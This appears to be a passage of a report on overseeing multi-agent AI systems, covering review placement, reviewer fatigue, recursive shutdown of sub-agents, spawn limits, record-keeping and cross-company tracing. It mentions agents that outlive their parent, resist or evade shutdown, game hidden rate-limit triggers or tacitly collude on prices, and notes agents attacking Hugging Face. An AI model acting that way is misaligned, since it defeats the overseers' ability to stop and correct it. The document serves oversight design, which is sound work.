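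The simulation includes a document indexer with 60 read-only tools and no agents downstream, an extreme case of wide permissions without reach. It scores 9.2, in the lowest of three risk tiers, and its impact and autonomy scores are so low that it would stay there even without the cap on T. The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier if its score is already close to the boundary, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim that it never can. For example, an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 without tools. Adding 14 read-only tools raises its score to 15.4, just above the middle tier's threshold of 15.2.

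### How Minimal Oversight places review

Where Narayanan and Nagaraj decide which agents to block, Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much review a system needs and where to put it. The theory separates an agent's raw competence, the share of its outputs that are right before anyone corrects them, from the quality after correction. If reviewers check everything and catch a share c of the errors, then

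Corrected quality = raw + (1 − raw) × c

The "masking index" is corrected quality divided by raw competence. In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The corrected quality is 90% and the index is 1.35, so the agent looks 35% more competent than it is.

Masking could hide a problem at the insurer. Suppose the invoice reader is right 90% of the time and the assessment agent catches 70% of its errors, so that 97% of the final amounts are right. If the reader's accuracy falls to 80%, it makes twice as many errors, but staff who look only at the final amounts see accuracy drop by just three points, to 94%. Azevedo therefore recommends recording results before and after every correction.

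The theory also gives the smallest share of outputs that people must review to meet a quality target:

Share to review = (target − raw) ÷ ((1 − raw) × c)

If 97% of the insurer's claims are right and reviewers catch 80% of errors, they have to review 83% of claims to reach a target of 99%. At ten minutes each, that takes about 69 hours a day. The formula assumes that reviewed claims are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so the insurer can reduce the work only by selecting claims that are more likely to be wrong.

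The graph matters because an agent's results depend on its inputs. Azevedo multiplies each agent's own competence by the combined quality of its inputs, and the user chooses how to combine their quality scores. If each of the four readers' findings is right 97% of the time, multiplying the four scores gives 88.5%, while taking the lowest gives 97%.

Azevedo advises correcting errors upstream first, especially in agents that supply several others. Reviewers should focus where an improvement would most raise the quality of the final output, even if more errors occur elsewhere. *Sherlock* (2025), a system that places automatic checks in agent workflows, is based on similar reasoning. It checks only some steps because checking just the last one would miss the chance to stop errors early, and checking every step would take too many resources.

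Another quantity, autonomy time, estimates how long a system can run before people have to intervene. It starts from the best quality the system can achieve, subtracts the target and an allowance for complexity, and divides the remainder by the rate at which quality declines. For a partly reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, Azevedo gets

(0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) ÷ 0.012 ≈ 5.3

time periods.

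The formula for how much work to delegate is less convincing. It assigns the most work to agents that are right about 75% of the time, over three times as much as it assigns to agents that are right 99% of the time. Azevedo's reason is that review rarely finds errors in very reliable work, but that doesn't justify delegating less of this work when people could simply review it less.

Most of Azevedo's results come from simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory. The formula for quality in a chain of agents came within 0.002 of the simulated values, while autonomy times were about 20% too long. Azevedo calls these internal checks and acknowledges that they include no comparison with strong alternative methods. The theory also assumes that agents err independently once their inputs are known, which is doubtful for agents that share a base model.

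### How much people can review

Reviewing each of the insurer's 2,000 daily children for five minutes would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 5% of claims with the largest payments, at ten minutes each, takes about 4.2 hours:

500 × 0.05 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.2

One person could do this in a day, but nobody would look at the other 475 claims or the 1,900 children that worked on them. The policy would miss many small overpayments. A fault that added $40 to every claim would cost $20,000 a day, and a reviewer might mistake it for a rounding difference in the 25 claims under review. The policy would also miss most claims that the agents wrongly rejected or underpaid, because those errors make the payment smaller.

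The insurer also cannot know which payments are the day's largest until the day is over, when the money has gone. To catch errors before payment, it would have to hold every payment above a fixed amount until someone has reviewed it.

A random sample of the remaining claims would cover some of these gaps. Twenty claims would take another 3.3 hours. If a fault affected 10% of claims, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of

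1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

For a fault affecting 1% of claims, the probability is only 18%. Based on the map, an addition that takes less work is to review the invoice reader's instructions whenever they change, since 500 child agents follow them each day.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates payments in the US food-assistance programme SNAP, supports combining targeted and ordinary review. When AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing only the flagged cases, and 25 met it when ordinary review was added. Even when AI flagged every detectable error, 27 jurisdictions met the target with both kinds of review, compared with 21 with targeted review alone.

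Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

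*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems.

Sending more work to a tired reviewer could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When a program sent the reviewer all 125 actions by a coding agent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions it considered riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows that extra review can let more dangerous actions through, but not how many reviews are too many.

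Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent.

### Testing the reviewers

The insurer can test what its reviewers catch by inserting claims with known errors among the real ones. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests. Airports already run similar ones, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices them. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

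Suppose the insurer inserts 40 errors over a month, and its reviewers catch 28 of them (70%) along with 14 real errors. If they catch 70% of real errors too, the claims they reviewed contained about 20, and they missed about six. With only 40 inserted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 55% to 82%, so the number of real errors in those claims could plausibly be from 17 to 26. The test doesn't measure errors in claims nobody reviewed. The insurer also has to remove the test claims before the payment agent acts on them.

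Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The insurer should therefore test its reviewers with missing invoice pages as well as wrong amounts.

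People can do much worse than 70%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 reviewers of scientific papers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major planted errors. Short training helped only a little.

Inserting errors might also lead reviewers to catch a larger share of errors than usual. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when only 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, and the insurer's test would raise the number of errors in the pile from 20 to 60. If the insurer ran the test for one month and then stopped, the 70% figure could be too high for the months that followed.

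### Risk scores built on guesses

Many of the numbers in these methods are judgements. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the penalties of 15 and 5, and a manager would assign each impact score. In *Bounded Agents*, the organisation gives each resource a blast-radius value between 0 and 1. Critics can reasonably object that a score such as 36.40 looks more precise than it is, because it is calculated from guesses like these.

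One reply is that an overseer needs only the order of the scores to decide where to look first, and the order may be right even if the values are wrong. This can be checked by changing the guesses and recalculating. For the six blocked agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, changing the penalty for each blocked agent upstream gives these rankings:

| Penalty | Highest score | Second | Third |
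|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position limits (35.0) | Counterparty exposure (33.2) | Breach alerts (32.4) |
| 5, as published | Breach alerts (36.4) | Position limits (35.0) | Counterparty exposure (33.2) |
| 10 | Breach alerts (41.4) | Report formatter (39.8) | Position limits (35.0) |
| 14 | Report formatter (47.8) | Breach alerts (45.4) | Position limits (35.0) |

Three different agents can come first, depending on the penalty, but the agents for position limits and breach alerts are in the top three at every penalty below 15. A reviewer with time for three agents can therefore choose those two with some confidence. The separate penalty for failed agents doesn't affect this ranking, because each of the six agents has exactly one failed agent upstream.

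A stable ranking can still direct reviewers to the wrong agent. With the published penalties, the breach-alert agent scores 36.4, while the trade-execution agent, the one that failed, scores 35.2. A reviewer who followed the scores would start with the breach-alert agent, even though it had passed its own test.

The insurer can check guesses about the strength of links in the same way. Suppose the invoice reader makes 10 errors a day and the photo reader makes 20. The insurer guesses that the assessment agent accepts 60% of the invoice errors and 20% of the photo errors, and that 90% of the errors it accepts lead to a wrong payment. The invoice reader would then cause 5.4 wrong payments a day and the photo reader 3.6. Changing the 90% can't reverse the order, because it applies to both. But if the assessment agent accepted 40% of the photo errors, the photo reader would cause 7.2 wrong payments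 a day and rank first.

To see how much this matters, the insurer could give each guess a range, such as 40% to 80% for invoice errors and 10% to 30% for photo errors, and have a program repeatedly draw random values from those ranges. If all values in each range are equally likely, the invoice reader comes first in 87.5% of draws. That justifies starting with the invoice reader, but not ignoring the photo reader.

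The ranges are guesses too, and varying them can't reveal a link that is missing from the map. The insurer can replace the most important guesses with measurements by inserting known errors into the readers' findings in a test copy of the system and counting how many lead to a wrong payment. If 30 out of 50 wrong invoice findings lead to a wrong payment, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 46% to 72%. The insurer can then rerun the ranking with the narrower range for that link to see which guess to test next.

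## Stopping agents and closing their records

At nine in the morning, the employee investigating the midnight payment may want to shut down the assessment agent, because it creates all the child agents. Four of those child agents could still be working on claims, and shutting down their parent won't necessarily stop them.

### Why children can outlive their parent

A child agent runs its own loop, so it can continue without its parent. If the parent stops and the software doesn't stop the child too, the child becomes an orphaned agent. It keeps its permissions and continues to cost money, although no agent is waiting for its result. Reid and colleagues attribute this to gaps in how organisations manage agents' identities and lifetimes.

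Some software is designed to let children continue after their parent stops. In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, a child keeps working if its parent finishes or reaches its time limit, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. This makes sense when a parent has delegated a long job and has nothing left to do. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes settings under which a child in Claude Code doesn't wait for the children it has created, and any that outlast it report to the main conversation instead. An overseer therefore can't assume that the work is over when a parent finishes.

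Child agents can also keep running by accident. In a forum thread, *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that spawned Claude Code instances did not shut down. The reply suggested that the cause was a bug in how Cursor's terminal manages programs. This is one user's report, so it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs.

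Stopping an agent may also leave ordinary programs running. A child agent in Claude Code can start a command that keeps running after the child's turn ends, and some of OpenAI's agents left programs behind in the July 2026 incident.

### Recursive shutdown

Recursive shutdown stops an agent, its sub-agents, their sub-agents and so on. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in December 2023 in *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, arguing that a user should be able to gracefully shut down an agent and every sub-agent it had started at any time. They left open how to ensure that agents create only sub-agents that a user can stop this way. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed recursive shutdown as a control that organisations should build in.

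OpenClaw now does much of this. If a user explicitly stops a parent's run, the software cancels the children from that run and all their descendants. Typing `/stop` in the chat that made the request also clears that chat's queue of work. However, an ordinary abort command that doesn't specify a run does not cancel the children. Operators need to know these differences before an emergency.

In Claude Code, Claude can restart a child agent that it stopped, with its full history, by sending it a message. If the user stopped the child, Claude Code refuses the message and informs Claude that the user cancelled the agent. This fits another principle from Shavit and colleagues, that an agent should not be able to interfere with a user's attempt to shut it down. According to OpenAI's documentation, users can ask Codex to stop a running child. That is convenient in normal use, but it relies on the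 parent, which may be the agent at fault.

The software also has to track which child agents exist. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes an option in which the parent's side keeps a register of the runs it has started and can cancel them and clean up afterwards.

### The order of a safe stop

For the insurer, a sensible order would be:

1. Block the creation of new agents. Otherwise the assessment agent starts four more children with the next claim, and the list of agents to stop is soon out of date.
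2. Signal every descendant, using the insurer's register. A parent that has crashed can't supply a list of its children.
3. Revoke the agents' credentials, in case one of them misses the signal or ignores it.
4. Cancel queued work, including retries and automatic restarts.
5. Confirm that nothing is still running.
6. Deal with actions that are half done.

The employee should make one exception and revoke the payment agent's access to money first, because payments are the most harmful thing the agents can do and the hardest to reverse. Shavit and colleagues treat stopping one category of action, for example by revoking financial credentials, as a separate option from shutting down the whole agent. For other agents, it is better to send the signal before revoking credentials, since an agent may need them to leave its work in order.

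When the program that runs OpenClaw's agents restarts, recently interrupted child agents resume from their saved transcripts, even if somebody killed the program without warning. This is useful after a power cut, but an operator who forgets about it and kills the program to stop the agents could find them working again after the program restarts.

An agent's acknowledgement of a stop signal doesn't prove that it has stopped. When a cancellation is incomplete, OpenClaw reports an error with the number of children it stopped and the number it failed to stop, so the operator can try again. A count of running agents can also be too low. OpenClaw stops counting an unfinished run after two hours, or after the run's own time limit and a short grace period if that is later, even though the agent may still be running. So the insurer should compare the register with evidence the agents don't control,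 such as the programs on its machines and the requests arriving at the model provider.

Half-done actions need the most preparation. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is stopped after sending two invitations to a five-person meeting. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not take place. In a hypothetical case at the insurer, somebody stops the payment agent after it has sent an instruction to the bank but before it has marked the claim as paid. If the agent later restarts without a check, it may pay twice. The fallback could mark the claim as uncertain so that a person checks with the bank first.

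Shavit and colleagues add that a complicated task might need a second agent to carry out the fallback. The insurer would then have to exempt that agent from its block on new agents and monitor it closely.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. They also describe a loan company whose staff can handle the 1% of cases where its chatbot normally fails, but could not cope if a fault disabled every chatbot at once. If the insurer stopped all its agents and people needed half an hour per claim, 500 claims a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour days. The insurer may do better to hold all payments and let the agents keep assessing claims, as long as somebody reviews the amounts before any money goes out.

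### Why limits have to exist beforehand

An employee can deal with four children one by one, but some systems could produce far more. In a constructed example, every agent may create ten children, down to five generations below the first agent. One run can then hold

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

agents. If each agent takes ten seconds to create its children, the run reaches this size in 50 seconds. A person who steps in after 30 seconds has 1,111 agents to stop, and one who takes 20 seconds longer has a hundred times as many. Only a limit that is already in force can act quickly enough. Nine tenths of the agents are in the last generation, so reducing the permitted depth by one would remove 100,000 of them.

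ClickHouse publishes the same limits of ten child agents per parent and a depth of five. However, the limit of ten applies to the different agents a developer lists for a parent. If the developer allows it, a parent can also create copies of itself for parallel work, and the published limits don't cover how many copies may run.

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives limits on depth, active children and the number running at once. The defaults of the four products compare as follows:

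| Product | Generations below the first agent | Number of agents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 running at once per session | Optional limit on turns |
| Codex | 1 | 6 open at once | 30 minutes per worker, in one kind of batch job only |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent; 8 running at once | No limit unless the user sets one |
| ClickHouse | 5 | 10 listed per parent; 50 different agents per run | None published |

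The Codex figures come from a version of the documentation whose examples use GPT-5.4, so the defaults may have changed. OpenAI advises users to keep the depth at one unless they specifically need more, because at greater depths a broad instruction to delegate can lead each new generation of agents to delegate again.

Anthropic first let child agents create their own children in June 2026, and capped the depth at five "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", according to its release notes, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026*. The default limit is now three. With ten children per agent, that change would reduce the largest possible run from 111,111 agents to 1,111.

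Anthropic also states that a session has no limit on its total number of children, so the current default would have lowered Claude Code's peak on LoopsBench but not capped the total. The limit of 20 doesn't apply at an effort setting called ultracode, and a finished child that resumes work takes up a place even if none is free.

OpenClaw's documentation gives two accounts of its limit of eight. The page on nested sub-agents describes it as global. Another edition of OpenClaw's page on concurrency applies it separately to each agent that creates children, so a child's own children don't count towards its parent's eight. On the first reading, at most eight children run at once. On the second, the limit of five active children per agent is the stricter one, and five generations could contain

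5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

active children. An organisation that relies on this limit should test which reading its version follows.

Lifetime limits are the weakest part of the table. OpenClaw sets no time limit on a child by default, so an orphan with an endless task could run until somebody noticed it. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents shut down automatically after a fixed time, and that platforms cap how often agents can call outside services and how many resources they can use. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents pause periodically until a person authorises them to continue. The insurer's children run for 90 seconds, so the three-minute limit in their templates is enough.

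### How long an orphan runs on

A time limit has to allow for the longest legitimate task, so an orphan may run for some time before reaching it. The child's software can stop it sooner by checking for a regular signal from the parent. For example, the parent's software might send a signal every 30 seconds, and the child's software might stop the child after three missed signals. The child would then stop 60 to 90 seconds after the parent fails, depending on how soon the next signal was due.

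Without this signal, the child's credential may be the only limit on it. A child that receives a 15-minute credential just before its parent fails can act for up to 15 minutes, or longer if it can renew the credential itself. Expiry stops only the actions that require the credential. The model can keep running and costing money, and the child can still write to any folder that doesn't check credentials.

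A signal every 30 seconds would be too slow for the insurer. Its child agents finish in 90 seconds, so an orphan would usually complete its work before missing three signals. With a signal every five seconds, the orphan would stop within 15 seconds.

Stopping sooner has a cost, because signals can get lost while the parent is working normally. Suppose each signal has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. For a child that works for an hour and expects a signal every 30 seconds, the trade-off is:

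| Missed signals before stopping | Longest time an orphan runs | Chance of stopping a child whose parent is fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 70% |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90 seconds | 0.012% |

Waiting for the third signal is a harder choice than it looks because real losses are often not independent. A two-minute network fault would block at least three signals in a row from every child, and the software would stop all the children. In the seqtk run, such a fault could have made all 20 children lose their work at once.

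One remedy is for the software to pause the child after three missed signals, saving its context and blocking further actions, and end it only if the signal has not returned within ten minutes. Whether to pause an agent first depends on what it does. Restarting an invoice reader wastes at most 90 seconds, so the insurer can stop it quickly. A coding agent may have an hour of unsaved work, which is a good reason to pause it. An agent that makes payments should lose its access to money after the first missed signal, even if it continues with other work.

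### Testing a stop

There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Neither Shavit and colleagues nor Reid and colleagues report testing shutdown across many agents, and the developers' documentation describes what a stop should do but gives no success rates.

An organisation can run its own tests. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults in a system of agents, such as unavailable sub-agents and delayed responses, and measuring whether the system contains them. The insurer could do this in a copy of its system by ending the assessment agent at random moments. Fifteen seconds after each stop, it would count the children still running, the credentials that still work and the claims left half done. Some tests should end the agent while a child is starting, while a child is waiting for a slow tool, or while a register is offline, because a stop is more likely to fail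 then.

If 100 such tests leave no child running, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of stops would fail under the same conditions. It would need about 300 clean tests to bring that figure down to 1%.

### What to keep after an agent ends

When an agent ends, the insurer should add to its register entry what the agent did and why it ended. For one of its invoice readers, a constructed closing entry might contain:

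- Identifier: invoice-reader-212
- Instructions: invoice reader, version 3, with the full text of the task
- Permissions: read the invoices for claim 212, until 10:03:05
- Links: created by the assessment agent; read version 1 of the invoice; sent a finding to the assessment agent
- Output: the finding
- Ended: 10:01:35, task finished

It is easy to leave out of a record why an agent stopped. If a register had listed all 20 children in the seqtk run only as "ended", a reader could not have told from it that some of the submitted code came from children cut off by the deadline. Codex avoids this problem in its batch jobs by marking a worker that stops without reporting a result as an error. The insurer should at least record whether an agent finished, crashed, reached its time limit, lost its parent or stopped on a person's order.

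An identifier also has to keep referring to the same agent. In Claude Code, a newer agent can take over an earlier one's name, so the software checks for this before delivering a message. Each agent also has a separate identifier that a newer agent can't take over, but a child that resumes work keeps its old identifier and appears as running again. When a child resumes, the insurer should add a new start and end time and leave the earlier entry unchanged.

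Default settings may delete evidence too soon. Claude Code deletes its child agents' transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. If a customer complained about a decision six weeks later, the transcripts showing what the child agents had read would be gone. OpenClaw keeps child agents' transcripts when a user resets a conversation, although the reset cancels any child agents still running.

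Storage is a small obstacle for the insurer, since complete traces at 400 megabytes a day would take up about one terabyte in seven years. Privacy is the harder problem because the traces contain customers' invoices, photographs and earlier claims. Shavit and colleagues warn that keeping such data creates risks for users, and that people may censor themselves if they don't know how others will use it.

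The insurer could keep the short closing entries for years and delete the full text of instructions, documents and findings after a few months. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted document to check whether a copy found later matches the original. Deleting the full text would make some errors impossible to explain. The entry would still show that the invoice reader had received an invoice and sent a finding, but not whether the invoice contained $480.00 or 4800.

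Two additions would reduce that loss. When someone disputes a claim or reports a fault, the software should suspend deletion for every claim the fault could have reached, or roughly 190 claims for the midnight payment. The insurer should also keep the links at least as long as the text. If a customer has the right to have a document deleted, the insurer can use the links to find which agents read it and where copies of its contents may remain.

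## Tracking agents across organisations, and what official rules ask for

The insurer can stop its agents and keep their records because it controls all of them. It loses some of that control when another company's agent does part of the work. For example, if a garage starts using an agent to write its invoices, the insurer's invoice reader relies on an agent that the insurer can't inspect, log or stop, and may not have in its inventory.

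Reid and colleagues warn that companies can misjudge such systems. A company may build a service for human customers and suppliers and treat it as a system that the company alone governs. Once a customer or supplier uses an agent, the system includes an agent that someone else governs.

### Three governance situations

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations follow a common framework, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform. In the third, an open environment, no one governs the whole, and an agent may deal with others whose owners are unknown.

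| Situation | Who can see the links | Who can act on them | Where the record breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, as far as its logs reach | The same organisation | At undeclared links and unlogged handoffs |
| Several share a framework | Each sees its own agents; whoever runs the shared environment may see traffic between them | Each can stop its own agents; the operator can suspend an agent from the shared environment | At the boundaries between organisations |
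| No one governs the whole | Each sees its own agents and their messages to and from strangers | Each can stop its own agents or refuse contact | At the first agent without a verifiable owner |

An "organisation" here can be a division or even a team. If the insurer's claims and finance departments ran their agents separately and kept separate logs, they could have the same problems as two companies. Buying a model from a supplier doesn't have this effect, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its supplier as jointly running one agent.

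Shared frameworks can work well. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Such flights are routine because both countries follow international rules. Some payment systems already cover agents. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each tell that an agent made a purchase, but not which other agents influenced it.

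Mistakes are harder to reverse once they involve another organisation. In another of their examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on a marketplace. During several days of negotiation, a manager lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The agreement with the seller is binding, so the company can't simply cancel it and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

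The basic problem in open environments is identifying agents. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people run themselves. An agent that cheats can return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each if those people ran all the agents. A list of Moltbook's agents would therefore be a poor guide to how many independent parties were involved.

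According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for verifying identities already exist, but no issuer is trusted by everyone. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates and became almost universal. Cancelling an identity is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for an agent that runs for months but should suit a child agent that runs for 90 seconds.

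### A chain through three companies

In a constructed example, an insurer's assessment agent, A, requests a car repair estimate from a repair network's agent, B. B requests the parts prices from C, an agent at a company that supplies them. C creates three short-lived child agents to look up the prices of a headlamp, a bumper and a door. One child agent misreads $260 as $2,600. C passes the wrong price to B, B includes it in the estimate, and the insurer pays $2,340 too much.

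The insurer has a contract with the repair network, and the repair network has one with the parts company. The insurer has no contract with the parts company and can't watch its agents.

The chain has five links: one between A and B, one between B and C, and three between C and its children. The insurer can see one of them, the repair network two, and the parts company four. Together, their records cover the whole chain, but no single company has all of it.

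The records are hard to join because each company numbers the job differently. The insurer files it as claim 731, the repair network as estimate 204 and the parts company as quote 5519. If the repair network didn't save the quote number with its estimate, someone has to match the two by time. If the network sends 600 requests an hour and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, about ten quotes would fit the estimate.

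The companies may also use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues note that this can happen with a field called "deadline" or "authorised", even when both sides use the same format. If the parts company records prices before tax and the repair network records them after tax, an investigator could mistake the difference for an error.

To stop the fault, the insurer can reject B's estimates, but it can't stop C. Switching to another repair network may not help either, since that network may buy its prices from the same parts company. If the insurer asked two networks for estimates as a safeguard, both could include the same wrong price, and their agreement would look like confirmation. To prevent this, the insurer has to know that both networks depend on the same parts company, two steps away from it.

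### Ways to join the records

Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the repair network would check the parts company's work and sign a report on it for the insurer. Reid and colleagues would have each company sign the record of what its own agents did, and have the companies keep a shared log that shows any later tampering. A signature commits a company to its record, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

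A signed quote of $2,600 for the headlamp, attached to the estimate, would show that the price was already wrong when it left the parts company, which a signed total alone would not show. The insurer could require signed quotes in its contract with the repair network, which would then have to demand them from its own suppliers. That would give the insurer evidence about C without a contract with C. But the parts company could still leave its three child agents out of the record it signs.

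Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, class such measures as agent infrastructure, which they define as the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that influence how agents interact with the world. The road-safety equivalent would be traffic lights and roundabouts rather than driver training. The infrastructure they propose would attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents interact, and help detect and undo harm.

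Their main tool for following a chain of agents is the instance ID from *IDs for AI Systems*. They point out that an OAuth token works for only one service, so it can't connect an agent's activities across companies or link a child agent's activities to its parent.

In the repair example, the insurer could create a random identifier for each claim and ask the other two companies to save it with their records, so nobody would have to match records by time. A new identifier for each claim also reveals less than a permanent one, because the parts company couldn't use it to count how many claims came from the same insurer.

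A company may also want to know who is legally responsible for an agent. Chan and colleagues call linking an agent to a person or company "identity binding", and stress that the identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only under certain conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The parts company could remain anonymous to the insurer until there was a dispute.

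Chan and colleagues also discuss certificates that make claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. They warn that certifiers may be incompetent or fail to check anything. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them, and a 2009 study found its certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A certificate stating that the parts company records all its child agents would provide little assurance unless somebody had tested the records.

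Shared incident records address the problem that a company may never see the harm its agent causes. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes infectious code or prompts to another company's agent. The first company can't observe the effects, so it depends on reports from others. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could file these reports themselves, although this could flood the system with false ones.

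Suppose the parts company discovers at noon that one kind of child agent has been misreading prices since nine. It can warn the repair network, but it doesn't know the insurer exists. If the warning lists the claim identifiers, the repair network can forward it and the insurer can find the affected payments in minutes. Otherwise, the insurer may have to discover the fault itself, as OpenAI had to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

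Companies have reasons to keep such failures quiet. Reid and colleagues observe that public incident databases contain mainly harms that were already public, so they miss the subtle failures that companies find internally. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, so that companies worry less about their reputations. They expect that holding anyone accountable for an incident will probably require some government intervention.

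Chan and colleagues catalogue research directions, and Reid and colleagues describe a selection of possible controls. None of this is evidence that the measures work across a chain of companies. IDs are also useful only if other companies recognise them. Chan and colleagues note that tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions can help a company even if few others adopt them. The insurer could therefore start by holding payments based on outside estimates for a day, so that staff have time to cancel them, while it negotiates over identifiers and signed quotes.

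### Who should hold the map

A complete map of the repair chain would show the insurer where the repair network gets its prices, and the insurer might then buy them directly from that source. The repair network therefore has a commercial reason to hide the link that the insurer needs to investigate the headlamp.

A map can reveal sensitive information even without the contents of messages, because it shows who deals with whom and how often. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity logs could help attackers pick valuable targets, and that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. For these reasons, they consider identity binding inappropriate for some uses of agents.

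Whoever holds the map also gains power over the companies on it. A marketplace that ran the map could see each seller's suppliers while offering competing agents. Chan and colleagues point out that a dominant company could benefit if its ID system didn't recognise competitors' IDs. They compare this to restaurants being unable to transfer their profiles from Yelp to Google.

The operator may also have to keep some of its rules secret. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits that slow or pause agents when they overuse a shared resource, and they want the exact triggers hidden so that agents can't game them. A company whose agents were paused could not then check whether the operator had treated it fairly, but an independent auditor with access to the triggers could check for it.

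A poor design could be hard to replace. Chan and colleagues cite as an example the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Any network can claim to have a route to another, and nobody can verify the claim. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version because each gains little by switching before the others do.

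Alternatively, each company can keep its own part of the record and release the relevant entries when something goes wrong. This exposes much less and is enough to trace one bad headlamp price, but the companies have to agree on how long to keep records and how quickly to answer requests. If the parts company deletes its records before a customer complains, investigators can't trace the price past the repair network.

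Separate records are much less useful for detecting patterns across many companies. Reid and colleagues describe pricing agents that observe one another's prices and learn that undercutting doesn't pay, so prices rise without the agents exchanging any messages. Each company's log would look normal, so detecting the pattern takes someone who can compare all the companies' prices.

Companies can sometimes share such patterns without sharing the underlying records. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This protects the data only if enough companies take part. If only two insurers contribute to a published total, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

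For most chains, it seems better by default for each company to keep its own records and have a contractual duty to disclose them after an incident, with pooled statistics added where harm may build up across companies. The case for a central map is strongest where a fault could spread faster than companies can answer each other's questions. But an agreement to share records covers only the companies that sign it. Reid and colleagues note that an open environment has no operator between the participants that could monitor them all.

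### The EU AI Act

Laws can require companies to keep records that they would not keep voluntarily. The most prominent candidate is the European Union's AI Act, which is binding and can apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the Act fits agents and concludes that policymakers will have to change their approach.

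Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of certain regulated products. The only insurance uses listed are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the insurer's car-repair claims would probably fall outside the list.

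In June 2026, the EU gave final approval to delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

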